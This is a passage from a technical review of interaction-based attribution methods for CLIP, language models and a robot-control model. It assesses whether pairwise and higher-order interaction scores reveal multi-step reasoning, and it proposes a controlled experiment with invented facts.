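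FIxLIP fits these scores by regression, as Faith-Banzhaf does, but it can give more weight to masks that keep most of the input. If n is the total number of words and patches, a mask that keeps m of them has the weight

p^m · (1 − p)^(n − m)

where p is the probability of keeping each word or patch. Setting p to 0.5 gives Faith-Banzhaf. With p = 0.7, a typical mask keeps about 70% of the input, which makes it less likely that the picture becomes unrecognizable or the caption ambiguous.

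CLIP processes the picture and the caption separately and compares them only at the end, so a thousand masked pictures and a thousand masked captions can be combined into a million outputs with only 2,000 runs. In tests, this made running the model over 20 times as fast and producing the whole explanation about five times as fast.

The main test used 1,000 pictures with captions. For each possible number of words and patches, Baniecki and colleagues used the explanation to predict which set would give the highest similarity and which the lowest. They ran CLIP on both sets and measured the difference in similarity. FIxLIP did better than existing methods, including some with single scores. It also found parts of the input whose removal made the picture and caption match better, which gradient-based methods missed. As expected, p = 0.7 worked best when less than half the input was missing and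 p = 0.3 when more was missing.

This is a real test of prediction, because an explanation can do well only if CLIP responds to the chosen masks as predicted. The result of a second test, which compared the predicted and true rankings of random masks, is less surprising because FIxLIP fits its scores to masks of this kind. The gradient-based methods, which are not fitted to such masks, reached a rank correlation of only about 0.5.

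CLIP's design also makes pairs unusually important. Suppose the model represented a picture by adding up a vector uᵢ for each patch, and a caption by adding up a vector wⱼ for each word. It compares the two by multiplying them. If we ignore the step that rescales both vectors to the same length, the similarity is

(u₁ + u₂ + …) · (w₁ + w₂ + …) = Σ uᵢ · wⱼ

where the second sum runs over every pair of a patch and a word. Each such pair can interact, and no patch or word has any effect alone, even though the model only adds within each input. The success of pair scores on CLIP is therefore weaker evidence that they are needed for other models, such as chatbots.

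### Finding the right object

Baniecki and colleagues also tested how well each method linked the objects named in a caption to the right pictures in a grid of four, a test like the one later used for the metagame. Assigning scores at random would give a result of 0.25.

| Method | What it scores | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | Single words and patches | 0.68 | 0.28 |
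| Shapley values | Single words and patches | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP | Pairs of a word and a patch | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | Single words and patches, and all pairs | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The last column mostly reflects the form of the explanations, since scores for individual parts of the input cannot match words to pictures. Baniecki and colleagues therefore call this a sanity check. The column for one object is a fairer comparison, and pairs have a smaller advantage there.

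XCLIP scored best with four objects but predicted the effects of masks poorly. Baniecki and colleagues think its predictions were poor because it ignores the effects of single parts and of pairs within the picture or within the caption. An explanation can therefore match words to objects well and still predict poorly what happens when we remove parts of the input.

Thies and colleagues later used ProxySHAP, which fits trees to masked outputs, to estimate the same kind of pair scores for 200 captioned pictures. With between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls, it did better on the mask test than both FIxLIP's original regression and ProxySPEX. Its correction step took about ten times as long without improving the scores. All three methods score pairs, so the comparison does not show whether pair scores are better than single scores.

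Other results are only illustrations. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction was between the word "doll" and a patch of the image that contained the word "dollar". The model seemed to be right for the wrong reason, and a single score for "doll" would not have revealed this. Kang and colleagues showed one photo of a dog with a basketball to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, and used SPEX to find an interaction between patches that the model needed to describe the photo correctly. Such examples are useful for finding possible errors, but they do not show how often the explanations are right.

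Large inputs remain difficult. For a version of CLIP that divides each image into 196 patches, an image and a 30-token caption have 25,425 pairs of features. Baniecki and colleagues suggest first choosing the 72 most important patches and tokens, then scoring only the 2,556 pairs among them. This can miss two features that matter only together. They also found that their explanations became less accurate as the number of patches grew.

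### Do pair scores help people?

None of these experiments measures whether seeing pair scores helps people understand a model better. Baniecki and colleagues cite user studies by Liang and colleagues as showing that people need to see pairwise interactions to understand complex models of images and text. They recommend further research on how usable their own explanations are.

A controlled study could show single scores to one group and pair scores to another, then ask both groups to predict how the model's output would change if certain words or patches were removed. It should record how long people take, since even the shortened list for CLIP contains 2,556 pairs. If people only have time to look at the top ten pairs, these may help them less than a good set of single scores, even if the full list predicts the model's behavior much better.

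## Evidence from multi-step reasoning

Some questions take several facts to answer, each of little use without the others. If a model combines such facts, they should have a large joint effect on its answer that scores for individual facts cannot express. Many questions in the HotpotQA dataset appear to have this structure. One example, from the paper that introduced the dataset, *HotpotQA* (2018), asks which team the most valuable player of a 2015 college basketball tournament plays for. One paragraph names the player, Buddy Hield (fact A), and another gives his team, the Sacramento Kings (fact B).

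The argument that A and B must interact has four premises:

1. The answer needs both A and B.
2. The model takes both facts from the input.
3. Masking a fact removes that fact and nothing else.
4. The output scale neither creates nor hides an interaction.

If all four premises hold, the model gives the right answer only when both facts are present, so their interaction is positive. But each can fail on real questions. The table shows idealized probabilities of the right answer.

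| Case | Neither fact | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The text mentions only one team | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The model already knows Hield's team | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another sentence repeats fact A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A heading reveals fact A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Where the premises fail

**The answer may not need both facts.** If the text mentions only one basketball team, a model can answer without finding out who won the award. HotpotQA's creators estimated that one paragraph is enough for about 6% of questions, but *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) sorted 100 questions of the Hield type by hand and found that only 27% required more than one step. For 35%, the other paragraphs contained too few plausible wrong answers, and for 26%, part of the question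 was enough to find the answer.

Early models took advantage of this. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) tested them with a probe that *Counterfactual Multihop QA* (2022) also uses. The probe turns each question into two inputs, each with only one of the two supporting paragraphs. A model that succeeds on both inputs did not need to see the facts together. By this measure, most of the progress on HotpotQA up to 2020 came from models getting better at answering without combining the facts.

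Multi-step reasoning is harder to detect when evidence is duplicated. Suppose a second sentence also names Hield as the winner. The model may still reason in two steps, but masking one copy of fact A changes nothing if the other remains, so the interaction between A and B in the full text is zero. SII, which averages over contexts, gives A and B a score of 0.5 and the two copies of A a score of −0.5. Repetition is common when a search engine supplies the text, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

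**The model may already know a fact.** HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, which most language models have seen in training. According to *GRASP* (2026), Google's Gemini scores competitively on HotpotQA without any text, but does much worse without text on MuSiQue, a more carefully built dataset. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) discusses cases where a model answers a multi-step question correctly but gets some of the individual steps wrong, probably because it recalls the final answer directly instead of working through the steps.

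**Masking may remove too much or too little.** Kang and colleagues mask sentences in HotpotQA, but their prompt also contains each article's title. The titles are not features, so they apparently stay in place under every mask. If a title such as "Buddy Hield" remains, a model may guess the winner without the sentence that names him. Masking can also remove too much. If the team appears in a sentence that begins with "He", masking the previous sentence leaves the model without the player's name.

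The output scale may hide the interaction. Kang and colleagues score an answer by its average log-probability per token, which cannot rise above zero. If one fact already brings the score close to that limit, a second fact can add little, so an interaction that is positive in log-odds can be negative in log-probability.

A low interaction score is therefore weak evidence against multi-step reasoning. The score may be low only because the model had already learned one of the facts, or because the text stated that fact twice.

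### Interaction without reasoning

A large interaction isn't reliable evidence of multi-step reasoning either. Suppose the question is which team Hield plays for, and the text reads "Buddy Hield won the award. He plays for the Sacramento Kings." The model needs both sentences, so they interact just as strongly as two facts in a chain, but the model only has to work out who "he" is. Exact-match scoring can also make two unrelated facts interact when the answer consists of both, because the answer is correct only if both are present.

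Inputs can also interact when they contain the same information. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that accept images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, without letting them write out their reasoning first. Some problems came as both a text and an image, each containing the whole problem. In 10.9% of cases involving the maximum flow through a network, a model given both forms gave an answer that it did not give with either form alone. The models may have misread one form and used the other to correct the error, or the longer prompt may have led to a different answer.

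*MultiSHAP* (2025) describes a model that was confident in its answer because of strong synergy between background words in the question and unrelated patches of the image, not because of the relevant object. A large interaction shows that the model's output depends on a combination of inputs, but not that the combination makes sense.

### HotpotQA and DROP

Kang and colleagues present the main evidence that interaction scores can find the facts behind a multi-step answer. They applied SPEX, which searches for large Fourier coefficients, to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on 100 questions from HotpotQA and 100 from DROP. The HotpotQA inputs had 8 to 127 sentences, and the reported DROP results cover paragraphs of 32 to 1,023 words.

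HotpotQA comes with human annotations of the sentences needed for each answer. To measure how well a method recovers these sentences, Kang and colleagues take its r most important groups and compute

Recovery = (1/r) Σ |S* ∩ Sᵢ| / |Sᵢ|

where S* is the set of annotated sentences and Sᵢ is the group ranked in place i. Each group's contribution is the share of its sentences that people marked. With r = 10, SPEX recovered more than Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap of order 3 at every number of masks tested, and it came close to its best result with few masks.

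This is a success for SPEX as a search method, since a random group would score only about 0.02 on average if three of 128 sentences matter. But the formula does not measure whether a method finds interactions. A group that consists of a single annotated sentence gets full marks, so listing the three annotated sentences as separate groups would give a perfect score for r = 3. Finding the full triple barely raises the best possible score, which is 0.9 with the triple and 0.87 without it among lists of ten groups with up to three sentences each.

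The comparison also leaves out methods that give each sentence one score. Even if they were included, the formula would be unfair to them at r = 10, because at most three of their ten sentences could be annotated ones, which limits them to 0.3. A fairer test would check whether the three highest-scoring sentences are the annotated ones. Without such a test, the recovery results cannot show that additive scores miss the evidence.

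Kang and colleagues also show one example with 128 sentences, in which SPEX ranks the three annotated sentences as the most important group of three. This is very unlikely to be luck, since there are 341,376 possible triples. However, the output scale could produce the same result without any reasoning. Suppose each of three sentences adds 2 to the log-odds of a one-token answer, starting from −4, and no other sentence matters. In log-probability, the three sentences have a joint interaction of −0.41, while every triple with an irrelevant sentence has none. The top triple would then be the three most influential sentences, which additive scores would also find.

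### What the gain in R² shows

The R² results are better evidence that interactions matter, because they include additive methods. The gap is largest for HotpotQA inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, where SPEX averages 0.87 and the best additive method averages 0.38. For inputs of up to 14 sentences, SPEX makes more model calls than there are different masks, so this result mostly measures how well SPEX describes known outputs rather than how well it predicts new ones. Still, SPEX uses only about 108 terms on average, so it is not just memorizing the outputs. With 64 to 127 sentences, the gap shrinks to 0.10.

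The model's response to masks is clearly not additive, but we can't tell from the gain in R² which groups cause this or why. The interactions could connect the two facts in a chain, but they could also connect repeated facts, or a pronoun and the name it refers to. Some of the gain could also come from the limited range of log-probability. To find out, we could keep only the interactions among annotated sentences, measure how much of the gain remains, and then repeat the calculation in log-odds.

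The problem is worse for DROP, where the features are words. A question about the total length of two field goals requires a model to find two numbers and add them. But the words "field" and "goal" also interact, as the words of any phrase might, and R² reflects both effects. Kang and colleagues have no annotations for DROP that would separate interactions due to arithmetic from those due to ordinary reading.

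Butler and colleagues found similar gains for ProxySPEX with 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They describe their method as identifying which combinations of inputs matter, and leave the question of how the model computes with them to other research. Both sets of results can reasonably be read this way.

### An altered trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to hit five people, and you can pull a lever to divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the people, and added that pulling the lever might strain you because you have not stretched. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and it answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

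To explain the error, they measured the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" under different masks. This difference has no upper limit, so saturation matters less than it does for HotpotQA. According to the Shapley values, both occurrences of "trolley" contributed to the error. SPEX also found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfit to the original puzzle, so that these words together trigger the familiar answer.

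That explanation is plausible, but people proposed it after seeing the result, and the experiment measured the interaction by replacing words with placeholders. A direct test would replace the words with others that fit the story, such as "wagon" for "trolley" and "switch" for "lever". With four words to keep or replace, there are 16 versions. If the error depends on all four words, replacing any one should make "true" more likely. Replacing four words with no large joint effect would serve as a control. We could also change "away from" to "toward". If the model is reciting the answer to the original puzzle, its output should hardly change.

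Kang and colleagues carried out one such intervention on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which got the altered problem right in only 11.8% of 1,000 attempts. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence, the one about stretching, although that sentence is one more reason not to pull the lever. When the researchers removed it, accuracy rose to 20.8%. This confirms that the sentence hurt the model's performance overall, but not that any particular interaction was responsible, because an additive explanation with a negative score for the sentence would also predict an improvement.

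### A grade for the evidence

In November 2026, Sanchez and Yu assessed SPEX on HotpotQA using their five tiers of evidence. They interpreted the purpose as showing that a language model really reasons from several facts.

| Tier | What it requires | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An accurate model, and an explanation that is faithful and relevant | Partial | SPEX is more faithful than additive methods, but its groups are hard to interpret |
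| 2 | A check against independent experts or knowledge | Partial | People marked a flat list of evidence, not groups that work together |
| 3 | Stable results that different users understand in the same way | Unaddressed | The meaning of a group is ambiguous, and no experts reviewed the results interactively |
| 4 | Success on many datasets, including some with known answers | Partial | SPEX works with any model, but researchers have tested it on few datasets |
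| 5 | Predictions that new experiments confirm | Unaddressed | The results have not led to tested ways to improve a model's reasoning |

The grades seem fair. If anything, the tier 1 grade is generous, because it relies partly on language models' high HotpotQA scores, which a model can achieve through memory and shortcuts.

For comparison, they rate the iterative random forest, a method for finding interactions in biological data, as robust on tiers 1, 3 and 5. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of its five candidate genes and gene interactions. Yu helped develop both this method and SPEX, and the method inspired the tiers, so its high ratings are not surprising. Biologists used the interactions to decide which experiment to run next. That step is missing for language models; the HotpotQA study only compares the interactions with existing annotations.

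### Why the scores cannot show the order of steps

To answer the question about Hield's team, a person would first find the winner and then look up the team. A model might instead collect every player and team, and then pick the player who won the award. The interaction between A and B would be the same in both cases, because swapping two features doesn't change the discrete derivative or any index built from it.

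*Layer-Order Inversion* presents evidence that a network does not always work out the steps of a multi-step question in their logical order. Even a perfect list of interactions would not show which order the network used, since the list depends only on the final outputs.

In the meta-attributions of Baniecki and colleagues, A's effect on B's score can differ from B's effect on A's score, which gives the interaction a direction. However, this direction may come from the attribution method used as a starting point. One newer approach instead gets a direction from the order of the words a model writes, and another gets it from the order of events in time.

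### Tracing evidence through written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. An image or sentence in the input can then affect the answer indirectly, by changing a step that the model later relies on. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VTRACE, which traces these indirect effects in models that accept images.

VTRACE first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later token, using the model's attention weights and internal vectors. It stores the results in a matrix W, scaled so that the largest entry is about 1. It then adds up the contributions along every path from one token to another:

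R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, and γ controls the weight given to longer paths. The entry of W² for two tokens sums over the paths with one token in between, W³ sums over those with two, and so on. The series ends after finitely many terms because a token can only affect later tokens.

Suppose a patch of an image contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to each of two words in the model's reasoning. Each of those words contributes 0.4 to the answer. With γ = 1, the patch's total contribution is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, five times its direct contribution.

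In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the important evidence is an officer's cap, which influences the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Among 176 image patches, the cap ranks 164th by direct contribution alone, 51st by its single strongest path, and 2nd by the sum of all its paths.

The researchers tested VTRACE on six sets of visual reasoning problems. They restored the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the model's original response became likely again. VTRACE scored 7.1% higher on average than the best of seven earlier methods. When they removed the highest-ranked tokens first, the likelihood fell faster, and VTRACE's score was 18.0% better. Without the sum over paths, its score for restoring tokens fell from 0.610 to 0.470, which shows that indirect effects matter for this task.

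VTRACE still gives each input token only one score. The paths could look the same whether the model writes "officer" only after seeing both a cap and a badge or after seeing either one. The method also discards negative contributions, so it cannot represent one piece of evidence canceling another. To balance images against text, VTRACE masks each separately and then both together, which is enough to calculate their interaction, but it then uses a Shapley value that splits the interaction equally between the two.

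The main test also scores the entire response, including the reasoning, so a patch can rank high because it supports a descriptive sentence that has no effect on the final answer. To show that a written step matters, we would have to change it and check whether the answer changes too.

### Earlier and later phases of a robot's task

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied OpenVLA-OFT, a model that controls a robot arm using two cameras, the arm's position and a written instruction. They divided each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases, such as approaching an object and moving it. A feature is one kind of input during one phase, such as the wrist camera during the first phase. To mask a feature, they replaced that input with an average one and ran the task again from the start, so that an early mistake could affect everything that followed. The value v is the probability that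 the robot completes the task.

Kim and Park measured the interaction of each earlier feature with each later one in 32 random contexts. They then retested the most extreme pairs in 32 new contexts, along with control pairs whose interactions had been close to zero. This matters because the most extreme of many noisy scores are usually exaggerated. In the new contexts, 52 pairs with positive interactions averaged 0.182, 38 pairs with negative ones averaged −0.066, and the 60 control pairs averaged 0.006. The positive interactions were also more consistent from pair to pair.

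They also report that later inputs raised the probability of success by an average of 0.082 when an earlier input was missing, about 3.3 times the 0.025 when it was present. This is weaker evidence than the retest because it covers only the 1,046 pairs with negative interactions, which are by definition pairs where one input helps more when the other is missing.

A robot that must grasp a cup and then place it on a shelf succeeds only if it does both, so the inputs for the two phases interact even if the robot uses them independently. A positive interaction therefore need not mean that the robot carries information from one phase to the next.

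The results for negative interactions show that the final outcome reveals little about the steps. In 62.5% of these cases on average, the later input made up for the missing earlier one, but the arm succeeded by a different path from its original one. Kim and Park could see this only because they recorded the arm's movements as well as the result. Their study covers one model in simulation, with phases taken from one successful run per task.

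### Tests with a planted chain

Nobody knows for certain which steps a model needs to answer a natural question, but researchers can avoid this problem by writing the chain of facts themselves. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping* (Berghaus, Zela and colleagues, 2026) does this with StepGame, a set of stories about the positions of objects. For example, a story might place A above B and B to the left of C, and the model must then work out where A is relative to C. Researchers can choose the length of the chain and add statements unrelated to it.

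Their models pick an answer from a fixed list without writing any reasoning. To give the models more computation, the researchers loop the middle layers, running them up to four times. Adding five irrelevant statements lowered the accuracy of three ordinary models by 16 to 19 points, but that of the looped versions by only 3 to 4 points.

Berghaus and colleagues tested what the extra passes do by letting them update only some parts of the input. Updating only the statements in the chain worked about as well as updating the whole story, while updating only the irrelevant statements barely helped. Shapley values attributed about two thirds of the gain to the story, most of the rest to the answer options, and almost nothing to the irrelevant statements. Here, additive scores separated the evidence from the distractions, but they did not show how the statements in the chain work together, because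 the researchers treated those statements as one group.

The same experiment shows a strong interaction. Updating only the question and story gave less than half of the gain, and updating only the answer options gave none, so more than half came from updating both. An interaction score cannot show the order of processing, so the researchers also ran four passes over the question and story, followed by four over the options. Accuracy was the same as with the usual joint updates, so the model can finish processing the story before it processes the options. This evidence comes from one model with 395 million parameters and one training run.

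StepGame also shows that a chain of statements need not produce positive interactions. If every statement places one object above another, a model could guess the answer "above" from any one of them. The statements would be redundant for a model that guesses this way, even though the question logically requires all of them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Evidence about current reasoning models is thin. The HotpotQA and DROP results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters that answer directly. Javadov and colleagues tested newer models but used only two inputs per problem. Their results do rule out one easy alternative, asking the model what it relied on. On a task about film genres, restoring a missing text or image changed the answer in 70.1% of cases for the median model and condition. The models' median predicted rate of such changes was no higher than 9.6%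 on any of the four tasks.

A better experiment would use documents about invented people and companies. Suppose one document states that Mira works for Tolvan (fact A) and that Tolvan has its office in Ostrel (fact B). It also states that Karsel, another company, has its office in Pell, and contains many similar facts. Researchers could then ask three kinds of questions about the same document:

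| Question | Score for A | Score for B | Interaction | Answer if Mira works for Karsel instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which city is the office of Mira's employer? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Pell |
| Who is Mira's employer, and where is Tolvan's office? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Karsel, Ostrel |
| Does the document state both A and B? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

The scores are the ones we would expect from an ideal model, where v is the log-likelihood of the original answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are the same for all three questions, but the interaction distinguishes the chain from the two independent lookups. It cannot distinguish the chain from a question that only checks whether both facts are present. The last column can, because only a model that follows the chain would change its answer to Pell.

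The design should also protect each premise of the argument:

- To make both facts necessary, the researchers could build the questions as in *MuSiQue* (2021), where the answer to one question is a name that appears in the next.
- To rule out memory, they could use the filter from *RECON* (2026). It gives each question to three language models without any documents and drops the question if at least two of them answer correctly.
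- To avoid misleading masks, they could replace a fact with a similar one about another person or company, so that every version of the document still makes sense.
- To check the output scale, they could report each interaction in both log-odds and log-likelihood.

When a model writes out its reasoning, it should write new reasoning for each version of the document, several times per version if it samples its words. The original reasoning already contains the name "Tolvan", so if we kept it fixed, masking fact A would hardly affect the answer. We could also change "Tolvan" to "Karsel" in the reasoning alone. If the answer changes to Pell, the model is using that written step.

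If we know which facts to change, we can change them and read the new answer without an interaction index. An index is useful mainly for finding those facts in a long document. A document with 128 sentences has 8,128 pairs. But scores for single sentences could also narrow the search, since the ten highest-scoring sentences form only 45 pairs, few enough to test directly. The fairest comparison would give both approaches the same number of model calls and count how often each finds the planted chain.
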